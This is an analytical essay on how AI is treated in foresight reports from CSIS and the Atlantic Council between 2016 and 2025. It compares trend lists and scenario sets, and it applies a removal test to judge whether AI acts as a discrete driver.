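# AI in the foresight publications of CSIS and the Atlantic Council

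## The two institutions, their foresight publications and how AI's place in them can be judged

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Atlantic Council are think tanks in Washington, D.C. Both publish foresight, which is structured work on several possible futures, meant to prepare decision-makers rather than to predict. Some of this work covers a single subject, such as alliances or Latin America after the pandemic. The general outlooks look five to thirty years ahead and cover war, trade, climate, population and technology worldwide, which leaves limited room for artificial intelligence (AI). They can present AI as a force that could change the outcome by itself or as one technology trend among many. This may have changed after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

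### The institutions and their foresight units

CSIS is a bipartisan nonprofit organization founded in 1962 and led by John Hamre since 2000, according to its profile in a report on alliances by Bates, Brannen and Kaplan (2020). Its foresight work is for leaders in government and business, and three of its units matter here. The *Risk and Foresight Group* was chartered to study near-term geopolitical risk as well as futures from 2030 to 2050 and beyond. Its staff followed trends in population, energy and the environment, technology, information, security and governance, ran seminars for congressional staff, and maintained Seven Revolutions, a body of research and presentations on the largest trends to 2050. The *Brzezinski Chair in Global Security and Geostrategy*, established in 2003, is a post for one leading scholar. CSIS now describes the chair's work as covering rising states, hostage-taking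 by authoritarian governments, diplomatic power and conflicts over identity. This description doesn't mention long-range foresight, but the chair produced the most recent CSIS scenarios. The *Futures Lab*, in the Defense and Security Department, applies statistics, AI models and wargames mainly to military competition. Its funders include the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Lockheed Martin, Meta and the AI company Scale AI.

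The Atlantic Council has a more openly political purpose, and its strategy papers advise the United States and its allies on how to defend a "rules-based international system". Its foresight comes from the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. For about a decade the unit responsible was the *Foresight, Strategy, and Risks Initiative*, under Mathew Burrows, a historian and former intelligence official. Burrows had been the principal drafter of *Global Trends 2030*, a public long-range outlook by the US National Intelligence Council. The two bodies had close ties, and in December 2012 the Atlantic Council released *Envisioning 2030* as a companion to *Global Trends 2030*, at a conference that a participant described in Scientific American's *Which World Will We Face in 2030?* The unit's successor, the *GeoStrategy Initiative*, combines foresight with drafting strategy for government and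 business leaders.

The web pages of both Atlantic Council units list technology as one field of work beside geopolitics and "non-traditional" security threats such as migration and climate change. The paragraph about technology is identical on both pages. It opens with the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" and does not mention AI. Office descriptions are weak evidence of what analysts think, especially when the text has evidently been copied, but they do show that both institutions started by treating technology as one of several parts of the future.

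### Trends, drivers and scenarios

A trend is a development already under way that authors expect to continue. An uncertainty is an open question whose answer would make a large difference. Both are drivers, or forces that authors treat as causes of how the future turns out. The series description in the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* also equates "trends and uncertainties" with "drivers of change". A scenario is a written account of one possible future, usually one of a contrasting set, and a scenario axis is an uncertainty whose outcomes distinguish the scenarios in a set. The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* follows roughly this order. It first describes structural forces, including technology, then identifies three key uncertainties and uses them to shape the scenarios.

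The council of a hypothetical fishing town wants to plan for 2040. Two trends look settled: the residents are growing older, and electric engines are replacing diesel ones in the boats. The council doesn't know whether the fish stocks will recover or whether the government will build a railway to the nearest city. Each of these two uncertainties has two possible outcomes, so there are four possible futures.

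| | Railway | No railway |
|---|---|---|
| Fish recover | A busy port that sells to the city and houses commuters | A prosperous but isolated fishing port |
| Fish do not recover | A commuter suburb with an empty harbor | A town that empties as its residents die |

The electric engines run in all four futures, and the outcomes would be the same if the planners had left them out. Aging is also present in all four, so it isn't an axis either, but a force can decide an outcome without being an axis. In the bottom right-hand corner, aging is much of the reason the town doesn't survive, since a town full of young families might have survived without fish or trains.

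Published scenarios seldom fit a regular grid. In *Three worlds in 2035*, Engelke, Lindsay and Saffo started from trends and uncertainties in geopolitics, the economy, demography, the environment, technology and society, and asked how these might interact. This method can produce three detailed stories without a grid, so the reader has to work out how they differ.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The frontier of 2019 was far behind that of 2026, so it would be unfair to fault a 2019 publication for not discussing systems that nobody had built. The Atlantic Council defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) for its survey respondents as an AI system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". Foresight publications often refer only to "AI", "automation" or "emerging technologies". Those terms also cover factory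 robots and face recognition, so a passage that uses them may not be about frontier AI.

### The publications

Before it had a yearly series, the Atlantic Council published general outlooks under a single author's name. Burrows (2016), in *Global risks 2035*, argued that the risk of major conflict had grown more than anything else since 2012. Burrows (2019), in *Global risks 2035 update*, declared that the period of sole American supremacy was over. CSIS published *Four Scenarios for Geopolitical Order in 2025-2030* in September 2020 and *Scenarios That Could Define 2035* in May 2025.

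The contents of the Atlantic Council's yearly series, Global Foresight, change from edition to edition. The first, *Global Foresight 2022* (2022), contained trends, scenarios, risks and opportunities, and six "snow leopards", the Council's name for little-noticed phenomena that could have large effects. *Global Foresight 2023* (2023) added the series' first survey of strategists and foresight practitioners and dropped the scenarios. *Global Foresight 2024* (2024) also had a survey and no scenarios. Scenarios returned in *Global Foresight 2025* (2025), but a set of interviews about AI replaced them in *Global Foresight 2036* (2026).

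| First published | Publisher or author | Publication | Method | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing in 2021 | CSIS | *Seven Revolutions* | Continuing trend research and a presentation | 2050 |
| September 2016 | Burrows | *Global risks 2035* | Analysis of trends and risks | 2035 |
| October 2019 | Burrows | *Global risks 2035 update* | Analysis of trends and risks | 2035 |
| September 2020 | CSIS | *Four Scenarios for Geopolitical Order* | Four scenarios, from trend analysis and expert interviews | 2025–2030 |
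| December 2021 | Atlantic Council | *Global Foresight 2022* | Ten trends, three scenarios, twelve risks and opportunities, six snow leopards | 2030 |
| December 2022 to January 2023 | Atlantic Council | *Global Foresight 2023* | Survey of 167 experts, 23 risks and opportunities, six snow leopards | 2033 |
| January 2024 | Atlantic Council | *Global Foresight 2024* | Survey of nearly 300 experts, risks and opportunities, six snow leopards | 2034 |
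| February 2025 | Atlantic Council | *Global Foresight 2025* | Survey of 357 experts, six snow leopards, three scenarios | 2035 |
| May 2025 | CSIS | *Scenarios That Could Define 2035* | Scenarios by the Brzezinski Chair, with experts' comments | 2035 |
| February 2026 | Atlantic Council | *Global Foresight 2036* | Survey of 447 experts, six snow leopards, interviews with five technology experts | 2036 |

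The table gives the horizons of the surveys and scenarios. The lists of risks and opportunities in the first three editions of Global Foresight cover only the year ahead, so it would mean little if AGI were absent from them.

*Global Foresight 2025* and *Global Foresight 2036* are consecutive editions, one year apart, although their titles suggest a longer gap. Through the 2025 edition, the Atlantic Council named each edition for its year of issue, or for the year about to begin when the first parts went online. It named the 2026 edition for its horizon, 2036. Respondents to the two editions' surveys answered questions about 2035 and 2036 respectively.

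### Five signs that AI is a discrete driver

A discrete driver has its own place in the structure of a publication, such that a different course for it gives a different future. In the fishing town, the railway is one and the electric engine is not. For AI there are five signs to look for:

1. AI is a scenario axis, so that one scenario differs from another because AI developed differently.
2. AI has a scenario of its own, a future that its authors define by what AI did or by what people did with it.
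3. AI has survey questions of its own, separate from questions about technology at large.
4. AI has a chapter of its own.
5. AI passes the removal test: if one took it out of a scenario, the outcome would change.

These signs can give different results, most obviously because of format, since a survey has no axes and a set of scenarios has no questionnaire. *Global Foresight 2023* contains no scenarios, so three of the five signs could not have appeared in it, whatever its authors believed about AI.

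The attention a publication gives AI also differs from the causal weight it assigns to it. A chapter or survey question on AI is evidence that the editors thought the subject worth the reader's time. After ChatGPT, they could think so without having a theory about what AI would do to the world. The surveys also cover war, demography, democracy and climate, and adding a question on AI takes the editors very little effort. Similarly, a chapter on AI can appear alongside chapters on the world order in which AI plays little part.

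AI may be missing from a set of scenario axes for two opposite reasons. Authors choose as axes the things they are unsure of. If they are convinced that AI will advance rapidly in every future, they will write it into all of their scenarios as a trend, like aging in the town, and it will not distinguish one scenario from another. If they think AI is unimportant, they will not make it an axis either. The removal test can tell these two cases apart, since taking AI out would change the stories only in the first.

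AI might also act through another driver. For example, the CSIS scenarios of 2020 center on the relative power of the United States and China, and a reader could argue that AI will determine which of the two is stronger. The removal test should count that causal link only if it is in the text. If the test counted links supplied by the reader, AI would pass it everywhere, and so would oil or education.

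Of the five, the removal test comes closest to showing whether AI can change the outcome by itself. It also depends most on judgment, because scenarios rarely describe what would have happened without AI, and two careful readers may disagree. Anyone can confirm a chapter or a survey question from a table of contents. The best evidence would be an AI axis, or a scenario devoted to AI, in a story that also passes the removal test. A question or a chapter alone shows little more than interest in AI.

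### What else changed around 2022

Five of the ten publications in the table came out before ChatGPT and five after. Comparing the two groups is a poor test of ChatGPT's effect, because other things changed in the same years that could produce the same differences, including the people who did the work.

Samuel Brannen was the leading figure in CSIS's Risk and Foresight Group and wrote or co-wrote seven of the eight signed publications on the group's page. Brannen had left for the Pentagon by early July 2021, according to AFCEA's *Brannen Sworn In as Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* (2021). The one signed publication without Brannen's name dates from September 29, 2021, and the page lists nothing later. Also in September 2021, CSIS (2021) announced the arrival of Benjamin Jensen, a specialist in wargaming and military innovation whose name is on most of the Futures Lab's recent work.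 The next general scenarios, in 2025, were written by Jon Alterman, holder of the Brzezinski Chair, who according to CSIS had led its Middle East program for more than 20 years. The author, the unit and the time horizon all changed between the CSIS scenarios of 2020 and those of 2025. If AI has a different place in the later set, possible reasons include ChatGPT and Alterman's interests.

The Atlantic Council lost two leaders of its foresight work, probably both in 2022. Burrows left for the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, to start a Strategic Foresight Hub with a colleague from the Council, Julian Mueller-Kaler. Stimson's announcement is undated, but the PDF of the first Global Foresight still listed Burrows as the Council's director of foresight in April 2022, and the introduction to the second no longer mentions Burrows, so the move was probably in 2022. Barry Pavel, the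 founding director of the Scowcroft Center and editor-in-chief of the first edition, had joined the research organization RAND by September of that year, according to Aviation Week's *New Positions, Promotions, Honors And Elections, Sept. 12, 2022* (2022). Matthew Kroenig, until then managing editor, became editor-in-chief. The reorganization of the foresight unit seems to have started earlier, as the latest item in the Atlantic Council's *Foresight, Strategy, and Risks Initiative in the News* is from June 2021. The leadership later changed again, and by December 2024 Andrew Michta was director of the GeoStrategy Initiative, according to a news item on the Atlantic Council's *Scowcroft Strategy Initiative* page.

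Peter Engelke, whom the Atlantic Council credits as the creator of Global Foresight, stayed with the series throughout. He wrote the snow leopards for the first edition and helped to write the scenarios in the fourth, which makes the Atlantic Council's before-and-after comparison somewhat better than the one at CSIS. But Burrows and Anca Agachi wrote the scenarios for 2030, while Engelke, Greg Lindsay and Paul Saffo wrote those for 2035. The editors' sense of continuity was not strong either, since in 2025 Engelke presented written scenarios as new to the series, although the first edition had contained three.

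The world also changed over these years. The 2020 and 2021 scenarios date from the pandemic. Russia then invaded Ukraine in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, and the leading result of the first Atlantic Council survey concerned Russia's possible collapse. A war in Europe takes up room that AI might otherwise have had in a general outlook, so the effect of ChatGPT could be larger than it appears in the publications.

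The two institutions are also not independent sources. Jensen was a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council before joining CSIS, and Burrows brought the methods of the National Intelligence Council (NIC) to the Atlantic Council, which was already publishing alongside the NIC. If both institutions treat AI alike, a shared professional habit may be the reason.

The surveys avoid some of these problems. Mary Kate Aylward, Engelke, Uri Friedman and Paul Kielstra wrote up all of the first three, and some questions were repeated from year to year. But the respondents changed, from 167 people, about 60 percent of them American, to 447, about half of them American. The first survey also went out in the autumn of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so the series has no clear baseline from before ChatGPT.

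## AI in reports that list trends and risks

Trend reports usually scan many fields for signs of change, group the findings under a few headings, and project each group forward to a chosen year. CSIS's *Strategic Futures* project, for example, scanned seven fields continuously.

Reports that group developments by what they are, rather than by what they affect, tend to discuss AI in one place. A trend report written in 1830 would have put the steam engine under technology, the growth of factory towns under population, and cheap cotton cloth under economics. Steam power played a large part in both the towns and the cloth, but readers would have learned this only if the writer had mentioned it again under those headings. AI is likewise a product of engineers, so it tends to appear under technology with robots and gene editing, while work, war and government have their own headings. It could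 appear there even if the writer believed that AI would determine the course of the whole century.

AI was also harder to project than population. Demographers can calculate a population for 2050 from long records of births and deaths. General outlooks in the 2010s had no comparable records for AI, and they mostly described its future in words.

### Jobs and automation in *Global risks 2035*

*Global risks 2035* (2016) combines trends ("megatrends"), uncertainties ("gamechangers") and scenarios, a method Burrows took from the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030*. He mainly argues that order was breaking down within countries and between them at the same time. Middle classes were frustrated, populations were aging, and the poorest regions were running short of water and food, while Russia and China were rejecting a Western-led order. The best outcome Burrows expected was a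 world of several powers that cooperated on a few matters, and the worst was two hostile blocs, with conflict almost inevitable.

In this long report, Burrows mentions AI four times, always alongside robotics and automation and in connection with work or productivity. He warns in the executive summary that these technologies, together with 3D printing, could upend both skilled and unskilled jobs, and that far more people might lose than win at first. In the chapter on aging, he suggests that the same technologies could make up for a shrinking workforce. He doubts that this would go smoothly, because pensions and healthcare might use up the money needed to educate skilled workers for high-tech industries. Both effects could occur together, since a country may have too few nurses and too many factory workers, but Burrows does not estimate which would be larger.

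The other two mentions are in a chapter called "Technology with downsides", where Burrows reports a dispute about growth. The economist Robert Gordon argued that none of the new technologies could raise productivity as much as electricity, sanitation and motor vehicles had. He pointed out that US productivity had grown by 1.59 percent a year over the previous forty years, against 2.39 percent over the previous eighty. Optimists such as Bill Gates answered that innovations take time to spread, and that nobody should rule out gains from robotics, automation and AI for at least another five to seven years. Burrows didn't settle the dispute, but he had a "hunch" that information technology and automated manufacturing would be the centerpiece of technological change up to 2035. His evidence was the growing number of robots in Chinese factories, so his forecast is about industrial automation and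 has little to do with frontier AI.

Burrows also discussed automation without mentioning AI. He expected further job losses to deepen political polarization in the West. In the chapter on conflict, he warned that highly automated command-and-control systems, combined with faster long-range weapons, made accidental clashes and rapid escalation more likely. The other weapons he worried about were precision missiles, cyberattacks and engineered viruses. His checklist for the incoming US administration listed four new technologies that could threaten national security: geoengineering, drones, synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

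The report ends with three main scenarios and two further sketches, and AI appears in none of them. In Fragmented World, globalization slows and countries turn inward. In New Cold War, hostile blocs form. In Strange Bedfellows, rival states cooperate against terrorists and criminals who have acquired cyber weapons and biotechnology. The sketches, one about aging and one about cities, describe trends that would affect all three scenarios.

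Even without the word, automation might still play a part in Fragmented World. In Burrows's account, new technologies eliminate jobs and widen inequality, the people who lose out turn against globalization, and governments harden their borders and let trade agreements lapse. The removal test has to include this causal chain, but AI is only a small part of it, and the chain would hold just as well without AI. The backlash was already visible in 2016, in the British vote to leave the European Union and in Donald Trump's candidacy, and Burrows traced it to digital technology in general, foreign competition and stagnant incomes.

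Strange Bedfellows is different because it depends on particular technologies. If terrorists had no cyber weapons or biotechnology, the rival states would have no reason to band together. The format therefore allowed a technology to determine the future, but in 2016 Burrows did not give AI that role.

### US-China rivalry in the 2019 update

Burrows wrote the update to cover what had changed since 2016, and he considered most of the earlier analysis still correct. He now thought conflict among the great powers was more likely, and he gave much more attention to relations between the United States and China. He believed the United States could avoid an absolute decline, but that open conflict with China would considerably increase the risk of one. He also feared that a deep economic downturn in China would spread to the rest of the world.

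The passage on jobs is mostly a recap with firmer wording. In the 2016 summary, AI, robotics, 3D printing and automation had "the potential to upend" occupations, whereas in the recap they "were already upending" them. The 2016 technology chapter, however, had already described the disruption as current. Burrows added that cheaper robots would prevent poor countries from growing rich as China had, by using low wages to attract factories.

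The use of AI by states is new in the update. In 2016 Burrows wrote at some length about authoritarian governments, which he thought were getting better at manipulating elections, censoring the media and watching citizens through social media, but he did not include AI in that account. In the update he writes that AI gives the Chinese government better ways to track dissent, although he adds that revolutions have happened before when they seemed very unlikely.

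Coverage of China's capacity to innovate changed in a similar way. The 2016 chapter on China covered research spending, universities, venture capital, schools that reward memorization, and hackers' theft of American designs. By 2019, Burrows reported that many experts thought China led in AI-based face recognition and also had an advantage in the large stores of data that AI systems need. Some American experts also believed that China's civilian research was more closely tied to its military, so it could put AI and robotics to both civilian and military use sooner. Burrows thought it was too early to say which country would win.

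Burrows was more definite about the consequences of the contest. If governments protected their technology sectors from one another, the world might split between incompatible standards, first for 5G mobile networks and then for the internet as a whole. Scientists who now work across borders might end up working for national advantage. He linked this division to the regional trading blocs already forming, and through them to the risk of another cold war.

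That brings AI closer to the update's three scenarios, but it still does not appear in them. In A New Bipolarity, growing protectionism is the main reason an American-led and a Chinese-led economic sphere arm against each other. Western governments do restrict Chinese access to sensitive technology, but because they fear losing intellectual property. In A Descent into Chaos, an economic collapse that begins in China causes the disorder.

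World Restored comes closest to giving AI a role. The great powers step back from confrontation, partly because China fails in its attempt to speed up innovation while suppressing freedoms, and new technologies arrive there more slowly than its leaders expected. Had its plans succeeded, China would have had less reason to compromise. But Burrows writes of new technologies in general, and slow growth caused by trade barriers has more influence on the outcome in his story. The powers later negotiate treaties that limit space, biological and cyber weapons.

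The first report presented AI as a threat to workers. The update also presented it as an instrument of governments, but neither publication included it in its scenarios. Because the update is much shorter and Burrows was selecting what had changed, its choice of subjects matters more than how often it mentions AI. The change may also have been quicker than the publication dates suggest. The update appeared in October 2019, but it refers to the "two years since" the first report and includes a chart from October 2018, so Burrows probably drafted much of it around the end of 2018. Both dates are well before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't be the origin of the link between AI and US-China competition in later Atlantic Council publications.

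### AI among the *Seven Revolutions*

CSIS began Seven Revolutions, its ongoing research and presentation on long-range trends, in 1992. An undated fact sheet, CSIS's *Seven Revolutions*, sets out the project's content under each heading. The latest source it cites is from July 2019, so it dates from around the same time as Burrows's update. Peterson (2004), in *Seven Revolutions*, had already listed the same seven forces under slightly different names.

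| Heading in 2004 | Heading in about 2019 | Items in about 2019 | Mentions of AI in about 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Population | Growth, aging, urbanization, migration | None |
| Resource management and environmental degradation | Resources | Climate, energy, food, water | None |
| Technological innovation and diffusion | Technology | Robotics, 3D printing, internet of things, AI, biotechnology | An item of its own |
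| Flows of information and knowledge | Information | Access and privacy, data growth, social media, fake news, knowledge and learning | Fake images and video; personalized teaching |
| Global economic integration | Economics | Globalization, inequality, dislocation, innovation | None |
| Conflict | Security | Multipolarity, the "gray zone" short of war, other threats | None |
| Governance | Governance | Political awakening, democratic decline, trust | None |

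The headings stayed the same, but the time horizon moved further into the future. Peterson's article went up to 2025. John Schaus, a fellow at CSIS, later gave a version that ran to "2035 and Beyond", according to World Politics Review's *John Schaus*, and the fact sheet runs to 2050.

AI is one of 28 items on the sheet, and its entry is a single sentence. CSIS expected rapid progress "in decades ahead" in narrow AI, which performs particular tasks, followed by a move to a world of artificial general intelligence, which it described as human-like and as having "revolutionary and startling implications". Burrows made no claim this bold in either of his reports. The AI entry has no figure or date, whereas many of the others include a figure, such as a population of 9.8 billion in 2050 or a 27 percent rise in energy demand by 2040.

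The prospect of machines with human-like intelligence also has almost no effect on the rest of the sheet. Under Information, CSIS warned that AI-generated fakes would make false news much worse and suggested that AI could help teachers fit lessons to each pupil, both uses of narrow AI. Under Economics, it cited an estimate that 85 percent of the jobs of 2030 did not yet exist, without giving a cause. Under Security, it discussed drones, missiles and terrorism. If machines with human-like intelligence arrived before 2050, at least the forecasts for work and energy would need to be reconsidered, which the sheet does not do.

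CSIS may not have taken its own sentence about general intelligence very seriously. The sheet, which gives most items only a sentence or two, may also have had no room to trace their effects under the other headings. Of the five technologies, AI was probably not the one that interested the staff most. In the introduction to the technology heading, CSIS called the present the "Biotechnology Century", and the further reading is about gene editing and the "Fourth Industrial Revolution".

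Samuel Brannen of the Risk and Foresight Group seems to have drawn more connections when he presented the material to an audience. Iventicheva summarized one of his talks in *Seven Revolutions of Public Affairs*, written for the Public Affairs Council, an association for people who manage companies' relations with government. In the talk, AI was described as already moving quickly toward human-like cognition. The summary also links separate headings, with changes in economics, information and technology making old security problems more complex, partly by enabling robotic warfare. A printed list can therefore oversimplify what its compilers thought.

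CSIS does not appear to have changed where it places AI since then. The short description on the *Seven Revolutions* web page had the same wording in April 2024 and October 2026. It lists population, resources, technology, information, security and governance, but not AI. It no longer includes economics, the seventh area. The page still links to an overview fact sheet.

The Seven Revolutions page more likely stayed the same because the work stopped than because CSIS's views held steady. CSIS's website lists Strategic Futures, the parent project, among former programs, and CSIS also keeps a copy of the Seven Revolutions page in its archives. Neither page has an end date or a reason, although Brannen's departure in 2021 may have been a factor. The old page is no evidence of how CSIS's analysts see AI in 2026. They may have changed their minds completely and published the result elsewhere.

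### Attention and causal weight

A newer CSIS list gives AI a prominent place, although it is a list of technologies and not a general outlook. *Seven Critical Technologies for Winning the Next War*, published in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, advises the US government on which technologies could matter most in competition and war. AI, together with machine learning, is one of the seven, but it is among the four for which CSIS advised the government to follow private investment. The other three are "sprint" technologies, for which the government would have to supply considerable money and effort itself.

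CSIS grouped the technologies by who should pay for them, so AI's place outside the sprint group does not mean that CSIS thought it less important. Companies were already investing heavily in AI, and letting them lead would be sensible advice to the government even if AI were the most important of the seven technologies. CSIS also had a practical reason to keep the list short. In *Report Launch*, a transcript of the event at which CSIS presented the study, Emily Harding explained that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would get nowhere by pursuing a hundred technologies at once.

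AI's move from one of 28 items in about 2019 to one of seven in 2023 also does not show that its standing rose, because population, water and democracy could not compete for a place on a list of technologies. A fair comparison would need two editions of the same list with the same scope, and Burrows's two reports come nearer to that than anything CSIS published. Even so, comparing them mainly shows which effects of AI had caught his attention. It is good evidence that by 2019 he had begun to think about AI as a tool of surveillance and national power. It is much harder to tell how much he thought the future depended on AI, because a sentence such as "AI will make rapid progress" is compatible with AI changing everything or very little.

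Trend lists can also be weak on timing. Burrows recounts that before work began on *Global Trends 2030*, two academics, Steve Weber and Eli Ratner, reviewed the series' four earlier editions. They praised the choice of drivers but found that the editions had underestimated the speed of change. A trend list can thus include the right item and still mislead readers about when they will need to act on it. It would be hard to show that CSIS's "in decades ahead" got the timing wrong, because the phrase is so vague.

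Trend reports can do better, as *Global risks 2035* shows for a different technology, the internet. The Atlantic Council and the University of Denver's Pardee Center had modeled several futures for it. In the base case, the benefits of digital technology exceeded its costs by nearly $160 trillion worldwide between 2010 and 2030. Strong security raised the gain to $190 trillion. In the worst case, where attackers undermined the internet, the world lost almost $90 trillion of potential benefit. The modelers treated one technology as a discrete driver by varying its course, though their numbers are open to doubt because they depend on many assumptions over twenty years. Burrows included no such exercise for AI in 2016 or 2019, and the *Seven Revolutions* fact sheet has none either.

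## AI in the CSIS scenarios of 2020 and 2025

Scenario writers commit themselves to more than writers of trend lists do, because they have to explain how one development leads to another. CSIS does not mention AI in the written findings of its 2020 scenarios. AI matters to one of the three scenarios in the 2025 set.

### How CSIS chose the axes in 2020

The Risk and Foresight Group published *Four Scenarios for Geopolitical Order in 2025-2030* in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Its sponsor was the Strategic Trends Division of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that works against weapons of mass destruction. As CSIS describes it, the work had four steps:

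1. Samuel Brannen and five colleagues reviewed the literature on the geopolitical, military and technology trends that would shape global security in 2025–2030.
2. They drew up a "threat matrix" of high-impact trends, which separated the highly likely ones from the highly uncertain ones.
3. Brannen interviewed defense and security experts, including some from the Department of Defense, under a rule that lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The interviews concentrated on why experts disagreed, and the team kept revising the matrix in response.
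4. The team took the most uncertain of the highest-impact trends as the two axes of a grid, which produced four worlds.

The last step matters most for AI because it keeps a trend from becoming an axis if the experts agree about it, however large its effects. A grid also has only two axes, so AI would have had to be more uncertain and more important than almost everything else to become one. AI's absence from the axes is therefore weak evidence that CSIS thought it unimportant. A better indication is whether AI is part of the background that the four worlds share.

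AI does not seem to be a main focus of the CSIS scenarios. The figures published with them compare the United States, China, other American adversaries and the global economy across the four worlds, but none is devoted to technology. The choice of interviewees may have contributed to this, since CSIS mentions nobody from AI companies or laboratories.

### Four combinations of American and Chinese power

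CSIS described the four worlds in videos and diagrams, and its written findings compare the worlds without naming them. The findings do not define the axes precisely. CSIS lists the relative influence of the United States and China, the relationship between them, and how well each recovers from Covid-19, then says that "these variables" form the two axes. Most of the findings depend on how strong each country is, so the grid is easiest to understand as a stronger or weaker United States combined with a stronger or weaker China.

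| United States | China | What CSIS found under these conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Stronger | The two compete more and more, but can cooperate on a few shared interests if American influence at least equals China's |
| Stronger | Weaker | North Korea is more willing to negotiate, and the risk of war is lower |
| Weaker | Stronger | Iran is more aggressive where it senses less American commitment to the Middle East, and extremist groups exploit the American retreat |
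| Weaker | Weaker | The risk of conventional or nuclear war is especially high, above all if the world recovers badly from Covid-19 |

Across the scenarios, the United States and China never cooperated fully, and their rivalry grew except where China lost the most influence. American alliances mostly held, though they were steadier in Europe than in Asia or the Middle East. The United States could use its allies to influence China's behavior, but only if it was willing to work with them and they preferred its leadership to the alternatives. CSIS thought the most likely outcome was a loose arrangement of many powers, in which countries such as India, Japan and Germany followed their own policies. Russia remained the most troublesome country for the United States, even as the Russian economy lost ground.

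Removing AI would not change the outcome in any of the four worlds. When the United States and China are both strong, their rivalry comes from that strength and their conflicting interests. When only the United States is strong, North Korea's readiness to talk follows from the balance of power. When only China is strong, Iran and the extremists react to an American withdrawal. When both are weak, the danger comes from poor recovery and the lack of a country able to keep order.

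CSIS also does not link AI to the strength of either country. The only cause of strength or weakness it discusses in any detail is recovery from the pandemic. This assessment is based on the written findings, and the videos may give technology a larger role. But if a technology had decided the outcome of one of the four scenarios, CSIS would probably have mentioned it in its key findings.

### Technological surprise

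CSIS discussed technology in one paragraph near the end of the findings. It expected military uses of technology to be "more likely to be evolutionary than revolutionary" and listed three kinds to watch, in order of their likely strategic importance:

1. hypersonic weapons, which are very fast missiles that can change course in flight, with conventional or nuclear warheads
2. autonomous systems, which are machines such as drones that can act without constant human control
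3. synthetic biology, which is the engineering of organisms

CSIS came closest to AI with the phrase "autonomous systems." Many of these systems run on AI, but the phrase describes what a machine does on the battlefield, and CSIS added nothing about the software. The list also reflects the interests of the agency that paid for the work. An agency concerned with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons has good reason to ask about nuclear missiles and engineered germs, and less reason to ask about computer programs that write text.

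CSIS did allow for developments it had not listed. It called technological and military surprises "black swans", meaning rare events that almost nobody foresees, but it also considered technological surprise in many ways inevitable. The two statements are compatible, since one can be sure that a surprise will come without knowing what it will be. But the grid had no place for such a surprise, because an axis needs outcomes that can be described in advance, such as a strong China and a weak one, and an unknown invention has none. CSIS could have added a fifth scenario in which one of the listed technologies gave a country a sudden advantage, but none of its four scenarios covered the possibility that technology might upset the whole forecast.

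The same group's *Seven Revolutions* fact sheet had already covered both AGI and AI-generated fakes, so the group is unlikely to have left AI out of the scenarios through ignorance. The fact sheet looked ahead to 2050, so the group could reasonably omit AGI from scenarios for 2025–2030. The distant horizon doesn't explain the absence of fakes, which CSIS already regarded as a growing problem.

The grid cannot be the whole explanation either, because CSIS experts also left out AI when they wrote without one. *World Order after Covid-19* (Brannen, Hicks and Jones) contains short forecasts for 2025–2030 and beyond by four members of CSIS's International Security Program, none of whom mentioned AI. Kathleen Hicks argued that talk of great-power competition obscured the independent role of countries such as France and India. Seth Jones expected several centers of power, which might line up as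 democracies against autocracies. Rebecca Hersman thought much would depend on how well the American economy recovered compared with China's. Todd Harrison expected any great-power conflict in the 2020s to begin in space, with jamming, lasers and cyberattacks.

Much of this reappears in the scenarios, including the many independent powers, the importance of recovery and the danger in space. The scenarios therefore probably reflect what a circle of defense experts was thinking about in 2020. Interviewing more people from the same circle would not have corrected an omission they all shared.

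### The 2020 forecast and the AI that followed

The period CSIS chose began in 2025 and has four years left, so any verdict on the forecast is provisional. Autonomous systems were a sound choice for second place on the list. By 2025, CSIS was citing them alongside aircraft carriers and fighter jets as examples of China's military progress.

It is harder to give CSIS credit for forecasting a surprise. ChatGPT surprised many people when it appeared 26 months after the scenarios, but a prediction of some unspecified technological surprise could hardly have failed. CSIS also expected surprises in weapons and in space, whereas ChatGPT was a commercial product that anyone could use. In fairness to CSIS, OpenAI first gave selected developers access to GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in June 2020, only three months before the scenarios came out.

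The 2020 findings also leave out two uses of technology that appear in CSIS's later scenarios, spreading disinformation and denying a rival technology. CSIS expected American adversaries to do more in the "gray zone", meaning hostile acts short of war, but it did not connect this to AI-made forgeries, which would fit under that heading. By 2025 CSIS was writing about limits on the technology that China could import from the United States and its partners. In the 2020 findings, the two countries compete through influence, alliances and military power, and CSIS does not discuss whether either could hold the other back by denying it technology.

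The claim that military change would be evolutionary may still be right. It is about how armed forces use technology, so the rapid progress of civilian AI since 2022 does not refute it.

### Two scenarios about national power

The 2025 set followed a simpler method. Jon Alterman drafted the scenarios, and CSIS then asked experts inside and outside the institution for comments, which it attached to the relevant passages. CSIS writes in its introduction to the series that the exercise should identify drivers and their indirect effects, help people notice early warnings, and prompt them to prevent the worst outcomes. It does not explain how Alterman chose his subjects. The full text of Alterman's *Scenarios Defining 2035* (2025), as reposted on another website, contains three scenarios, and CSIS does not appear to have added a fourth.

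Each of the three scenarios follows the consequences of a single development, and all three could happen in the same world. Because the series had no axes, Alterman could have added a scenario about AI without dropping any of the others. The lack of one is therefore stronger evidence of indifference to AI than AI's absence from the 2020 grid. It is not proof, because CSIS offered the series only as a way to think about "aspects" of the world in 2035.

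In CSIS's *China Stalls*, Alterman describes how China's rise might lose momentum. Growth slows as an economy matures, and China's population is aging and shrinking. In 2010, every ten Chinese of working age supported about four people too old or too young to work. On current estimates, every ten will support ten by 2075 and thirteen by 2093. He also cites a collapsed property bubble, weak productivity growth, leaders who distrust entrepreneurs, and tensions with the United States that restrict the supply of technology. A poorer China would attract less admiration and lend less abroad. Its financing of overseas development projects had already fallen from $87 billion in 2016 to $3.7 billion in 2021. China would also have to choose more carefully which military capabilities to buy, and it might fall behind India.

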